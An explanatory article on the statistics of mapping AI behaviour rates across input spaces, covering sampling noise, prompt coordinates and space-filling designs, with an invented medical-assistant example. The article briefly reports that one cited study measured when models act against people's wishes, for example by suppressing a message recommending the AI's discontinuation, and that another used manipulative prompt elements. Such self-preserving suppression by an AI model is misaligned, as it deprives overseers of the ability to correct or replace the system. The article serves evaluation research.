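# Designing test sets that map how an AI system's behaviour varies across its inputs

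## What is a behaviour map, and how does it differ from a benchmark score?

A behaviour map is a statistical estimate of how often an AI system does a particular thing at every point in a stated range of inputs, with a margin of uncertainty at each point. The behaviour might be refusing a request, repeating a false claim or telling someone to see a doctor. The inputs are prompts, the texts that a person or program sends to the system. Most published figures on AI behaviour are benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed collection of prompts, and its score is usually an average over the whole collection, such as the system refusing 98 of 100 harmful requests. That score does not show what the other two requests had in common, or how the system would respond to a new request that resembles them.

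To draw a map, an evaluator chooses the prompts, decides how many times to send each one, and fits a statistical model that predicts behaviour at untried prompts. Most of the methods come from the statistics of computer experiments, a field that developed around simulations of things such as combustion and circuits. Language models differ from those simulations in important ways, including that they can give different answers to the same prompt.

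### Why one prompt gives many outputs

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a number for every token in its vocabulary, and a formula turns these numbers into probabilities. Longjohn, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, set it out for statisticians:

$$P(\text{token } v) = \frac{\exp(\ell_v/\tau)}{\sum_u \exp(\ell_u/\tau)}$$

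Here $\ell_v$ is the number for token $v$, and $\tau$ is the temperature setting. Suppose there are only two tokens, with numbers 2 and 1. The first has a probability of 0.73 at temperature 1, 0.88 at 0.5, and more than 0.9999 at 0.1. The software draws one token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text. An early draw changes the probabilities for all later draws, so two answers that happen to open with "This is probably" and "Please don't wait" can end in opposite advice.

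At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding). Evaluators like this setting because it should make results repeatable, but some variation remains. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces this mainly to server load. Servers process requests in batches, whose size varies with load. Batch size changes the order in which the chips add numbers, which changes how the results are rounded. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports distinct outputs in about 24% of gpt-4o-mini's runs at temperature 0.

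Some newer models do not let the user control temperature. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes that GPT-5 does not let the user set it, and according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*, that model ignores temperature and two related settings that restrict sampling to the likelier tokens. Even where temperature 0 is available, if the public will use the system with random sampling on, greedy decoding tests it under conditions the public will not encounter.

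### The behaviour rate

A judge, which may be a person, a fixed rule or a second language model, scores each output 1 if it shows the behaviour in question and 0 if it does not. The *behaviour rate* of a prompt is the probability that a *run* (one output drawn for that prompt under fixed settings) scores 1. An evaluator estimates this rate by sending exactly the same prompt repeatedly under the same settings and taking the share of runs that score 1. Each repeat is called a *replicate*. With $r$ runs and a true rate $p$, the estimate has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/r}$. For a true rate of 0.85, the standard error is 0.11 after ten runs and 0.04 after a hundred.

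A single run is a very poor guide to the rate. As Longjohn and colleagues point out, a prompt with a rate of 0.6 and one with a rate of 0.99 may both return a 1. In their refusal test, they gave gpt-4o-mini 100 harmful prompts, and it refused 98 under greedy decoding. When they drew 50 runs per prompt at temperature 1, their best estimate was that only 94 prompts had a refusal rate above 0.95, and at least one had a very low rate. Ten runs per prompt left the count much less certain, because a prompt with a true refusal rate of 0.9 produces ten refusals out of ten about 35% of the time. The gap between 98 and 94 is modest and comes from a small test of one model, but a developer relying on the greedy run would have missed several requests that occasionally get through.

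Longjohn and colleagues assume that the judge always gives the same verdict on the same output. If the judge is a sampled language model, its verdicts may vary, which adds to the variation between runs. Any mistake the judge makes consistently shifts the measured rate, and running more replicates will not reveal the error.

### A running example

The following example and its numbers are invented. A medical assistant answers questions from the public, and an evaluator is studying when its output advises seeing a doctor. Two *coordinates* place each prompt in the input space. Symptom severity, $s$, goes from 0 (a paper cut) to 1 (an emergency). The user's stated reluctance to see a doctor, $u$, goes from 0 (none) to 1 (a flat refusal). The evaluator can do at most 400 runs.

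So that there is a truth to compare estimates with, let the average behaviour rate at each point be

$$f(s,u) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(2 - 6s + 4su)}$$

The evaluator does not know this formula. It gives these rates:

| | No reluctance ($u=0$) | Some ($u=0.5$) | Flat refusal ($u=1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial symptoms ($s=0$) | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| Moderate ($s=0.5$) | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.27 |
| Emergency ($s=1$) | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.50 |

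In an emergency, then, the assistant nearly always recommends a doctor to a willing user but does so only half the time for a user who refuses to go. An evaluator who changes one input at a time could easily miss this. Koehler and Owen (1996), in *Computer Experiments*, warn against that method because inputs can act jointly. From a baseline of a trivial symptom and a willing user, raising the reluctance alone leaves the rate at 0.12, and raising the severity alone takes it to 0.98. The evaluator would naturally conclude that reluctance makes no difference and predict a rate of 0.98 for the reluctant emergency patient, nearly double the true rate.

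### Three parts of a score

Severity and reluctance do not determine a prompt. "Crushing chest pain since this morning, but I hate hospitals" and "my left arm aches and I'm sweating, I'd rather not bother anyone" might both sit at $s=0.8$, $u=0.5$, and the assistant may well treat them differently. Write $x_i$ for the coordinates of prompt $i$, and $y_{ij}$ for the score of its $j$-th run. Then

$$y_{ij} = f(x_i) + w_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

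The map is meant to estimate the surface $f(x)$, which is the average behaviour rate over all prompts the evaluator would count as having coordinates $x$. The wording effect $w_i$ is the difference between prompt $i$'s own rate and that average. The sampling noise $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the difference between the score from one run of the prompt and the prompt's own rate.

At the point just mentioned $f$ is 0.77. Suppose the chest-pain prompt has a rate of 0.85 and the left-arm prompt 0.69, so that their wording effects are +0.08 and −0.08. A run of the chest-pain prompt that scores 1 then has sampling noise of +0.15, and one that scores 0 has −0.85. For yes/no scores the variances at a point obey a simple identity:

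$$f(1-f) = \operatorname{Var}(w) + \operatorname{E}[\,p(1-p)\,]$$

where $p = f + w$ is the rate of a single prompt. If these two prompts stand for all the wordings, the left side is 0.177, the wording term 0.0064 and the sampling term 0.171. A difference of sixteen percentage points between two ways of describing the same emergency makes up less than 4% of the variance of a single score. Worse, the left side depends on $f$ alone. An evaluator who runs many different prompts at one point, once each, gets a string of 0s and 1s with the same variance whether wording matters enormously or not at all, and only replicates can separate the two.

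The choice of coordinates determines which variation belongs to the surface and which counts as wording. If the evaluator adds a third coordinate for how medically specific the description is, some of the variation previously attributed to wording becomes part of $f$.

Benchmark statisticians usually divide the variation into two parts. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates prediction noise, which comes from different answers to the same question, from data noise, which comes from the particular questions in the benchmark. Prediction noise corresponds to $\varepsilon$, and data noise covers both $f$ and $w$. Combining $f$ and $w$ is reasonable for an average, because both make the score depend on which questions were sampled. A behaviour map has to separate them, because its purpose is to show the part of the data noise that follows the coordinates.

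The evaluator's means are limited, and a *design* is the chosen set of prompts together with the number of runs for each. With $n$ prompts and $r$ runs of each, the budget is

$$N = n \times r$$

The total number of runs is the number of prompts times the runs per prompt, or the sum of the individual run counts if they differ. The 400 runs in the example could be spent on 400 prompts run once each, enough for a 20 by 20 grid over severity and reluctance. They could also be spent on 20 prompts run 20 times each, which would estimate each rate with a standard error of at most 0.11, but on a grid of only 4 by 5.

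### Average, worst case and map

How to spend the budget depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Take two more constructed assistants, and sort their users simply into mild and serious cases:

| Rate of advising a doctor | Mild symptoms | Serious symptoms | Average, half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant A | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Assistant B | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

A benchmark with equal numbers of mild and serious cases gives assistants A and B the same score, even though A behaves roughly as a doctor would hope and B sends people with colds to the clinic and leaves people with chest pain at home. On a more realistic benchmark, where nine users in ten have mild symptoms, A scores 0.36 and B scores 0.84, so anyone who reads a higher score as greater caution will choose B, the dangerous one.

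Koehler and Owen list integration, optimisation and approximation among the goals of a computer experiment, and these carry over to average, worst case and map. An average is an integral of the surface, weighted by how often each kind of input occurs, so it always depends on some assumption about the users, stated or not. In the running example it is about 0.49 if every combination of severity and reluctance counts equally. For a random sample of prompts, the variance of the estimated average is

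$$\frac{\sigma_B^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_S^2}{N}$$

with $\sigma_B^2$ the variance of behaviour rates between prompts and $\sigma_S^2$ the average sampling variance within a prompt. For a fixed $N$ only the first term can shrink, and it shrinks as $n$ grows. Someone who wants nothing but the average should therefore run as many different prompts as possible, once each, provided that a new prompt costs no more than a repeat.

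A search for the worst case first needs a definition of "bad", since a low rate of sending people to the doctor is a fault only when they need one. Among emergencies in the running example, the lowest average rate is 0.50, for users who flatly refuse to go. A sensible search would stop testing paper cuts early and concentrate its runs on emergencies with these users. It would include odd phrasings, because the worst single prompt may be the worst because of its wording. An average over these runs would be useless as an estimate of ordinary behaviour.

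A map needs prompts across the whole space, including regions where few users go and nothing seems wrong, but it can also partly serve the other two aims. An evaluator can use the fitted surface to compute the average for any mix of users without new runs. Koehler and Owen also note that a fast approximation allows millions of trial evaluations, which can provide starting points for a search, though they prefer standard optimisation methods for the final stage. The map can still miss worst cases because it estimates $f$, an average over wordings. A reassuring value at some point does not rule out a particular sentence there that makes the assistant fail nearly every time.

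### Where the methods come from

The standard starting point is *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*, a review by Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989). They considered programs that took a lot of computation to run and always returned the same output for the same inputs. They proposed treating the unknown output as one realisation of a random process. This gave them a way to predict the output for untried inputs with little computation, a measure of the prediction's uncertainty, and a principled way to choose which inputs to run.

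In a companion paper, *Designs for Computer Experiments*, Sacks, Schiller and Welch (1989) used nine runs of a program to model the breakdown of propane under heat as a function of two reaction rates. They then checked the model's predictions by running the program on a grid of 101 by 101 points. Their squared error was an eighth to a tenth of that from a conventional nine-point design with a quadratic fit. They attributed much of the success to how smoothly the output depends on the inputs in problems of this kind. The propane result doesn't show whether a language model's behaviour is similarly smooth, which would have to be tested.

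Running the same input twice through a program of that sort wastes money. JMP's *Space-Filling Designs* (2025), a guide to statistical software, still advises that replication is irrelevant for systems with no variability. A language model does have variability, and $\varepsilon$ is often the largest part of its score.

Statisticians faced this problem before it arose with language models, because many later simulators contain deliberate randomness. In *Analyzing Stochastic Computer Models*, Baker, Barbillon and colleagues (2020) discuss a model of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in Liberia in which each contact between people transmits the disease only with some probability. They write the output as $y(x) = M(x) + v$, where $M$ is the average output at $x$ and $v$ is noise whose variance may change across the input space. For yes/no scores, the variance has to change with the rate of yes answers,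 $p$, because it equals $p(1-p)$, which is largest when $p$ is one half and zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. Repeated runs at the same input give "a pure look at noise" (*Replication or exploration?*, 2017), but they leave fewer runs for new inputs. Baker and colleagues treat that trade-off as a central difficulty of design.

Their basic equation has no term for the effect of wording. An engineer who enters two reaction rates, with everything else fixed, has specified the input completely, whereas an evaluator who enters a severity of 0.8 and a reluctance of 0.5 must still choose one sentence from the very many that fit those values.

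## How can prompts be given coordinates?

With 400 runs, the evaluator of the medical assistant can test only a tiny fraction of the prompts people might type, and must estimate behaviour on the rest from nearby tested prompts. The running example gave each prompt a severity and a reluctance, which determined how near prompts were to each other. Real text doesn't come with these numbers, so the evaluator must assign them. The resulting map is useful only under the *smoothness assumption*, which is that prompts with similar coordinates have similar behaviour rates.

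The evaluator can give prompts coordinates by writing them from a template with controlled parts, using a model that converts text into a list of numbers, or having a language model rate each prompt on a few named features. (Other models' past scores on the same prompts can also serve as coordinates, mainly in adaptive testing.) One prompt from the example will show how these three methods differ: "Crushing chest pain since this morning, but I hate hospitals", with a severity of 0.8 and a reluctance of 0.5.

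### Templates with controlled factors

A template is a text with slots. "[Symptom] since this morning[attitude]" produces the chest-pain prompt when the slots hold "Crushing chest pain" and ", but I hate hospitals". Before running any prompts, the evaluator, ideally with a doctor's help, rates the first phrase 0.8 for severity and the second 0.5 for reluctance. To turn a point back into a prompt, the evaluator fills the slots with phrases that have those values, if such phrases exist. Leaving the attitude slot empty lowers reluctance to 0 and keeps severity at 0.8, so comparing the two prompts isolates the effect of the attitude phrase.

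*Are LLMs Vulnerable to Preference-Undermining Attacks (PUA)?* (2026) writes a template as a function, $p = g(x, S, D)$, where $x$ is the task, $S$ is one of two system instructions (tell the truth or appease the user), and $D$ records which of four manipulative elements are present. This gives $2 \times 2^4 = 32$ versions of every task. The experiment covers all of them, which reveals joint effects such as the one between severity and reluctance.

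Full coverage soon becomes impossible. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 factors in 11 scenarios to see what leads models to act against people's wishes, for example by suppressing a message that recommends discontinuing the AI. Five of the factors have two values, and the others have between three and eight. Multiplied out, that is 7,372,800 combinations per scenario. The team collected 628,653 runs in total, across 23 models, so they drew each factor's value at random and fitted a model in which every factor adds its own amount to the log-odds of the behaviour:

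$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = b + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

The additive formula needs only 42 free numbers for one model in one scenario because it assumes that each factor's effect on the log-odds does not depend on the other factors. This assumption fails in the running example, where the log-odds are $-2 + 6s - 4su$. The last term makes reluctance matter in emergencies but not for paper cuts, whereas the additive formula would give it the same effect on the log-odds in both.

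Templates also restrict what the evaluator can ask. Järviniemi and colleagues found it difficult to design scenarios in which all 12 factors made sense, and they call this the biggest obstacle to adding more factors. A medical template can likewise produce implausible combinations, such as "A paper cut since this morning, but I would rather die than see a doctor". The resulting map also leaves out anything real users write that doesn't fit the template's slots.

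A subtler problem is that every slot value is also a wording. If "crushing chest pain" is the only phrase at 0.8, the estimate of $f$ there includes the effect of that wording, and adding replicates will not separate the two. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026), which tests whether models reproduce classic psychological effects such as conformity, describes each persona in one sentence and acknowledges that these sentences share words with several of the measured outcomes. The apparent effect of an agreeable persona might therefore come partly from the model echoing its instructions. The remedy is to write several phrases for each level.

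An evaluator can also start from real messages and edit them. In *Green Shielding*, Li, Sanchez and colleagues (2026) first altered medical exam questions one factor at a time, such as by adding an anxious sentence or changing the narration to the first person. They then used a language model to rewrite real patients' messages as neutral clinical descriptions. On the running example's map, this rewriting would move the chest-pain prompt to zero reluctance. Across several models, it made the lists of possible diagnoses shorter and more plausible, but the lists missed more of the likely conditions and more of the dangerous ones. Editing keeps the variety of real symptoms but gives the evaluator less control, because the rewriting removes several factors at once and the evaluator has to trust the language model not to change the clinical content.

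### A grammar, and a grid that keeps the winners

A grammar is a template whose slots can be optional, repeated or nested. *Diverse Prompts* (Santos, Julia and Nascimento, 2025) used one to build prompts for seven reasoning tasks. Each prompt contains a request, a question and an instruction on how to answer. The grammar can add a role for the model to play, any number of worked examples, and an instruction to think in a set number of steps, from one to ten. A list of rule numbers records the choices, so changing a number produces a new prompt.

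An algorithm called MAP-Elites then sorted the prompts into a grid. It started with 50 random prompts and scored each by the share of 50 task questions that the model answered correctly with it. Each prompt's cell in the grid depended on its number of examples, length in words and number of reasoning steps. The algorithm placed a prompt in its cell if the cell was empty or if the prompt scored higher than the one already there. It then randomly altered some of the prompts and repeated the process, for ten generations.

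In 21 of 28 combinations of task and model, MAP-Elites filled more than 60% of the cells on the grid of examples against reasoning steps with prompts scoring above 55%. Random search did so in six. But the 55% threshold is low because six of the seven tasks have two possible answers. On 50 such questions, a prompt that left the model guessing would pass about 24% of the time. All four models were small, with fewer than ten billion parameters.

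Each cell in this grid shows the best prompt that the search found there, which can be far from typical, so the grid is not a behaviour map. In the medical example, the chest-pain and left-arm prompts, with rates of 0.85 and 0.69, would share a cell, and the grid would keep only the 0.85. The gap between the best and the typical prompt tends to widen as the search tries more prompts in a cell, and luck in the scores widens it further. If ten prompts all left the model guessing, the best of their ten scores would average about 0.61. So a cell may look better than its neighbour only because the search spent longer there. Logging every prompt would not fully fix this, because the algorithm breeds new prompts from earlier winners. The same bias is useful for finding failures. If prompts are scored by how badly the assistant behaves, each cell holds the worst case found so far.

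Coordinates that are easy to measure may have little to do with behaviour. The features in this study are exact, because a program can count examples and words, but they predicted performance poorly. Santos and colleagues report correlations with performance of about −0.21 to −0.24 for the number of examples and prompt length on two of the tasks, and close to zero for reasoning steps.

### How cells multiply

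Adding more axes in the hope of catching the right one is expensive. With $k$ levels on each of $d$ axes, a grid has $k^d$ cells:

| Axes | Cells at five levels each | Runs per cell from a budget of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 16 |
| 3 | 125 | 3.2 |
| 4 | 625 | 0.64 |
| 6 | 15,625 | 0.026 |

With only severity and reluctance as axes, the evaluator can do 16 runs in every cell. Adding the user's age and the message's length, language and politeness would leave at least 97% of the cells empty for the same number of runs. The evaluator then has to fill in those cells by assuming either that behaviour changes smoothly from cell to cell or, as in *Propensity Inference*, that the factors' effects are additive. Two or three well-chosen axes are therefore usually more useful than a dozen plausible ones.

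### Sentence embeddings

An embedding model turns a text of any length into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers. Developers train such models so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The usual measure of nearness is cosine similarity,

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert}$$

which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. An embedding model might turn the chest-pain prompt into 256 numbers, none of which is its severity.

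Embeddings have the widest coverage of any method here. They give coordinates to every message in a log of real conversations without anyone deciding in advance what matters. Turning a chosen vector back into text is much harder. Lin, Letham and colleagues (2026) point out in *Embedding by Elicitation* that it requires a separately trained decoder. An evaluator can instead use the nearest prompt in an existing collection, but that prompt may be far from the chosen vector. Lin and colleagues also note that a statistical model fitted to very few observations in thousands of dimensions yields almost no information.

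The standard response is to reduce the number of dimensions. Principal component analysis, for example, finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most and keeps the first few. Those directions reflect how the texts differ in general. Among medical prompts, the first might separate skin complaints from heart complaints, with mild and severe cases mixed together in each group. In *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?*, Zhou and Xu (2026) reduced the embeddings of questions from a large reading and writing test and found that questions of different difficulty were similarly mixed together.

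### Does similar text mean similar behaviour?

In *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) tested a version of the smoothness assumption on four benchmarks. They recorded the scores of 8 to 14 models on each prompt and checked whether prompts with similar embeddings also had similar patterns of scores across the models. They found that this was true to some extent, but named shared points of failure as the likelier cause. This modestly supports the assumption, but the models are now old, and the result concerns patterns of scores across several models rather than the behaviour rate of a single one.

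Small edits that reverse the meaning are a harder test for similarity measures. In *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, Frias (2026) audited software that uses cosine similarity to decide whether a rewritten instruction still means the same thing. In a sentence about participants with chest tightness, changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left a similarity of 0.9608, while some faithful rewrites scored as low as 0.869. The software approved all 56 altered instructions and did worst on changed quantities and on "must" softened to "should".

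A similarity measure that follows vocabulary gets both reversals and paraphrases wrong, because people usually reverse a sentence's meaning by changing a word or two and paraphrase it by changing most of the words. When Frias compared reversals that kept most of the words with paraphrases that did not, the reversals scored closer to the original in every pairing in 13 of 18 tests. When he matched the pairs for shared words, the best two of nine embedding set-ups ranked a paraphrase above a reversal 79% to 90% of the time. Embeddings can therefore capture some of the difference in meaning, but differences in vocabulary outweigh it. His sets were small, with ten pairs of each kind and one annotator. In a single example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), negating one of two nearly identical sentences raised their similarity from 0.96 to 0.98.

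Embeddings also often fail to distinguish numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 embedding models on questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each paired with two answers that differed only in the figure, such as 20% or 5%. The correct answer's vector was closer to the question's 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. The best model reached 74% on one number format. The test data were synthetic and financial, but the paper's motivating example is medical. Notes recording blood pressures of 120/80 and 180/110 have nearly identical wording.

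Suppose that "I have a temperature of 37.5" and "I have a temperature of 41.5" have almost the same coordinates, but the assistant sends a willing user to the doctor 12% of the time for the first and 98% for the second. A map that assumes behaviour varies smoothly would predict about 55% for both. Each prediction would be off by about 43 percentage points, in the cases where the evaluator most needs the map to be accurate.

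No other choice of coordinates guarantees smoothness either. On one logic task in *Diverse Prompts*, nearly every prompt that passed the 55% threshold contained no worked examples, so performance dropped sharply between zero examples and one. But a sharp drop along a named axis is easy to find and describe, whereas in an embedding the evaluator may see only that two neighbouring points give different results, with no obvious reason why.

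### Features that a language model rates

The third approach is to have a language model rate each prompt on a few defined features. Given definitions of severity and reluctance, the model might rate the chest-pain prompt 0.8 and 0.5. Like embeddings, ratings can place any text, but they can also capture a negation or a dangerous temperature that embeddings miss, provided the model detects it. Ratings measure only the features that someone has defined.

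The largest use of the idea is for test questions. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), GPT-4o follows a written rubric to score how much of a given ability each question demands, from 0 to 5. The resulting collection has 16,108 questions with 18 ratings each, according to *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026). Researchers use these ratings to predict whether a model will answer a question correctly. Eighteen axes with six levels each make about 100 trillion cells, so the predictions depend almost entirely on extrapolating from the rated questions.

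ReElicit, the method that Lin and colleagues introduce, keeps to far fewer features and lets a language model invent them. Its purpose is to improve system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a model before any user writes to it. Each system prompt gets one score, the model's accuracy on a fixed set of 250 or 500 questions, and the budget allows only 30 scored prompts. A round goes as follows:

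1. A language model receives the prompts scored so far, with their scores, and proposes features that might explain the differences. Each feature comes with a description of what 0 and 1 mean. The method collects five such sets.
2. The same language model rates every prompt on these features, this time without the scores, so that it cannot simply copy success into the ratings.
3. A statistical check fits an emulator on some of the prompts and predicts the scores of the rest. The set of features with the smallest error wins, and the previous round's set competes too.
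4. The emulator picks five promising points. For each, the language model writes a prompt, rates it, and revises it to close the largest gaps between its ratings and the target.

For a task about spotting sarcasm, one of the first features was how explicitly the prompt names cues such as exaggeration or a mocking tone. The chosen sets typically had two or three features. Even with only 5 to 25 scored prompts to learn from, they predicted the scores of held-out prompts better than a constant guess. On ten tasks, ReElicit was the best of five methods or statistically tied with the best. Skipping the revision step lowered final accuracy by an average of 0.009, a small but statistically clear loss, which suggests that the first prompt written for a target often misses it.

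So a chosen point can be turned into a natural prompt, at least roughly, which embeddings alone do not allow. The result is encouraging for behaviour maps, but indirect. ReElicit searches for the best prompt, and its score is an average over hundreds of questions, which reduces the effect of any single input's quirks. Lin and colleagues expect small changes in a system prompt to change such an average gradually. A behaviour map might instead measure how often an assistant tells the sender of one particular message to see a doctor. That rate is not averaged over many inputs, so it may change less gradually.

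### When the rater is wrong

Ratings can be consistent and still wrong. When Lin and colleagues repeated the ratings three times, fewer than 4% of the values had a standard deviation above 0.05, which shows that the rater was consistent. Zhou and Xu compared language models' ratings of question difficulty with difficulty measured from test data, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. The best result was 0.578, from GPT-4.1, and the newer GPT 5.4 tended to rate questions as easier than they were. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), Gemini matched the labelled grammar level for 19% of 258 essays, compared with about 50% for the reference rater. Another automatic rater missed the labels by an average of 0.6 to 1.8 levels, depending on the trait, always in the same direction.

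An error in one direction relabels the axis. If the rater calls everything 0.2 less severe than a doctor would, the surface keeps its shape, but anyone who looks up the rate for an emergency will read it off at the wrong place. Random errors blur the surface. Suppose that half the prompts have a true severity of 0.2 and half of 0.8, all from willing users, with rates of 0.31 and 0.94. If the rater swaps the two for one prompt in five, the measured rates become

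$$0.8 \times 0.31 + 0.2 \times 0.94 = 0.44 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.8 \times 0.94 + 0.2 \times 0.31 = 0.81$$

The measured difference is about 0.38, while the true difference is 0.63, so the assistant looks much less responsive to severity than it is. More runs will not correct this, because they only measure the same mixed rates more precisely. The misplaced prompts also look like large wording effects, because the assistant responds to one in five of the supposedly mild cases as it would to a serious one.

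Rating errors do more damage where behaviour changes sharply with the coordinates. Lin and colleagues prove that if every rated coordinate lies within $\eta$ of an ideal one, the best surface that the ratings can support is wrong by at most $BL\eta$, where $B$ and $L$ measure how sharply behaviour changes with the coordinates. The proof assumes that ideal coordinates exist and that behaviour is smooth in them. A careless severity rating does little harm where the assistant's advice barely changes with severity, but it matters a great deal near the severity at which the assistant starts sending people to the doctor, so an evaluator should have doctors check the ratings there. Changing the rater halfway through a study is also risky, because a newer model may place the same prompts elsewhere on the axis and make the assistant appear to have changed.

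## Which prompts should be tested?

Once prompts have coordinates, an evaluator can choose them by location. The simplest way is to fix the whole list before seeing any results. The emulator relies on nearby tested prompts, so the list should leave no large part of the input space empty. Statisticians call such a list a *space-filling design*.

A useful measure of emptiness is the design's largest gap, or *fill distance*. This is the distance from the most isolated point in the space to the nearest tested prompt:

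$$h = \max_x \min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert$$

Deng, Kang and Lin (2025), in *Design of Experiments for Emulations*, connect this gap to the emulator's error. For outputs without noise, and a surface as smooth as the emulator assumes, the largest error anywhere is at most

$$C\,h^{q}\,\lVert f\rVert$$

where $q$ grows with the assumed smoothness, $\lVert f\rVert$ measures how complicated the surface is, and $C$ does not depend on the design. A smaller gap therefore gives a better guarantee.

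That guarantee doesn't account for sampling noise. JMP's guide recommends space-filling designs when variability between runs matters far less than the form of the statistical model. Yes/no scores from a language model often don't meet this condition, so filling the gaps is necessary but not sufficient.

### Random points and their gaps

In the medical example, random sampling means drawing a severity and a reluctance between 0 and 1 for each prompt, with every value equally likely. Reading the digits of $e$ after the decimal point in pairs gives a sample that anyone can check. The first four are 7182, so the first prompt has a severity of 0.71 and a reluctance of 0.82.

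Eight prompts chosen this way include none with both a severity above 0.52 and a reluctance below 0.59, so the evaluator would learn nothing directly about willing users with serious symptoms. The largest gap is 0.55, at the corner where a fully willing user has an emergency. The nearest tested prompt has an average behaviour rate of 0.64, while the true rate at that corner is 0.98. Prompts chosen with the digits of $\pi$ happen to have a smaller largest gap, 0.40, but an evaluator who draws only once cannot count on that.

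A larger sample shrinks the gaps but does not remove them. If the evaluator uses the whole budget on 400 random prompts, about 37% of the cells in a 20 by 20 grid will still contain no prompt, while others will contain two or three.

### Latin hypercubes

McKay, Beckman and Conover introduced the Latin hypercube in 1979 as a more even way to sample. It divides each coordinate into as many equal bands as there are prompts and puts exactly one prompt in every band. If $l_{ij}$ is the band number of prompt $i$ on coordinate $j$, its position is

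$$x_{ij} = \frac{l_{ij} - 0.5}{n}$$

For each coordinate, the band numbers are 1 to $n$ in some order. This version places each prompt in the middle of its band. Replacing 0.5 with a random number between 0 and 1 places the prompt at a random point within the band.

An eight-prompt version is easy to build by hand. The prompts' severity bands run in order from 1 to 8. Their reluctance bands start at 5 and go down by three each time, with eight added whenever the result is below one, which gives 5, 2, 7, 4, 1, 6, 3, 8.

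| Prompt | Random (severity, reluctance) | Latin hypercube (severity, reluctance) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71, 0.82 | 0.06, 0.56 |
| 2 | 0.81, 0.82 | 0.19, 0.19 |
| 3 | 0.84, 0.59 | 0.31, 0.81 |
| 4 | 0.04, 0.52 | 0.44, 0.44 |
| 5 | 0.35, 0.36 | 0.56, 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.02, 0.87 | 0.69, 0.69 |
| 7 | 0.47, 0.13 | 0.81, 0.31 |
| 8 | 0.52, 0.66 | 0.94, 0.94 |
| **Largest gap** | **0.55** | **0.36** |
| **Closest pair** | **0.10** | **0.35** |

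The evaluator then writes a prompt for each point. For the last point, the prompt might be "My face is drooping and I can't lift my arm, but I'm not going to any hospital."

The Latin hypercube's largest gaps are at two corners: trivial symptoms with a flat refusal, and an emergency with a willing user. The tested prompt nearest the second corner now has a rate of 0.87, much closer to the corner's true rate of 0.98. Reversing the order of the reluctance bands would move the gaps to the other two corners without changing any distance between prompts. One of those corners is an emergency with a flat refusal, where the assistant's advice is most worrying, so the order in the table is better.

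One prompt per band does not guarantee a good spread. If the reluctance bands ran from 1 to 8 in the same order as the severity bands, all the prompts would lie on a diagonal line. The largest gap would be 0.71, worse than in the random sample. Severity and reluctance would also always rise together, so the evaluator could not separate their effects. An ordinary 3 by 3 grid of nine prompts leaves a largest gap of only 0.24, but it tests just three levels of severity.

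Latin hypercubes have a stronger justification for estimating an average. McKay and his co-authors proved that if the output only ever rises, or only ever falls, as each input increases, the average from a Latin hypercube has a variance no greater than that from a random sample. Lin and Tang (2022), in *Latin Hypercubes and Space-filling Designs*, also give a later result by Stein, which shows how large the saving is for large $n$:

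$$\operatorname{Var}(\text{average}) \approx \frac{1}{n}\Big[\operatorname{Var}(f) - \sum_j \operatorname{Var}(f_j)\Big]$$

Here $f_j$ is the main effect of coordinate $j$, which is how the rate changes with that coordinate after averaging over the others. In the running example, $\operatorname{Var}(f)$ is about 0.067. The main effects of severity and reluctance account for 0.052 and 0.012 of this, so a Latin hypercube removes about 95% of the variance.

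Sampling noise makes the saving a much smaller share of the total variance. With one run per prompt, wording and sampling noise together add about 0.183 to the variance of each score, and spreading the coordinates does not reduce that. The total falls from 0.250 to 0.186, or by about a quarter.

### Maximin and minimax designs

Johnson, Moore and Ylvisaker proposed two designs in 1990 that use distance directly. A *maximin* design keeps the prompts apart, by making the distance between the closest pair as large as possible:

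$$\max_{\text{designs}}\; \min_{i \ne j} \lVert x_i - x_j \rVert$$

A *minimax* design makes the largest gap as small as possible:

$$\min_{\text{designs}}\; \max_x \min_i \lVert x - x_i \rVert$$

A maximin design with two prompts puts them in opposite corners of the square, such as a paper cut with a willing user and an emergency with a flat refusal. They are 1.41 apart, but the other two corners are each 1.0 from the nearest prompt. *Incremental space-filling design based on coverings and spacings* (Nogales Gómez, Pronzato and Rendas, 2021) gives a minimax pair with one coordinate at 0.5 for both prompts and the other at 0.25 and 0.75. These prompts are only 0.5 apart, but every point in the square is within 0.56 of the nearer one.

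Minimax matches the error bound more closely, but it is much harder to compute. Evaluators therefore often use maximin, which tends to push prompts to the edges, where extreme combinations may be implausible or hard to write. Separation still has some value of its own. Deng and colleagues report that when the emulator assumes a smoother surface than the real one, the error bound depends on both the largest gap and the ratio of that gap to the distance between the closest pair.

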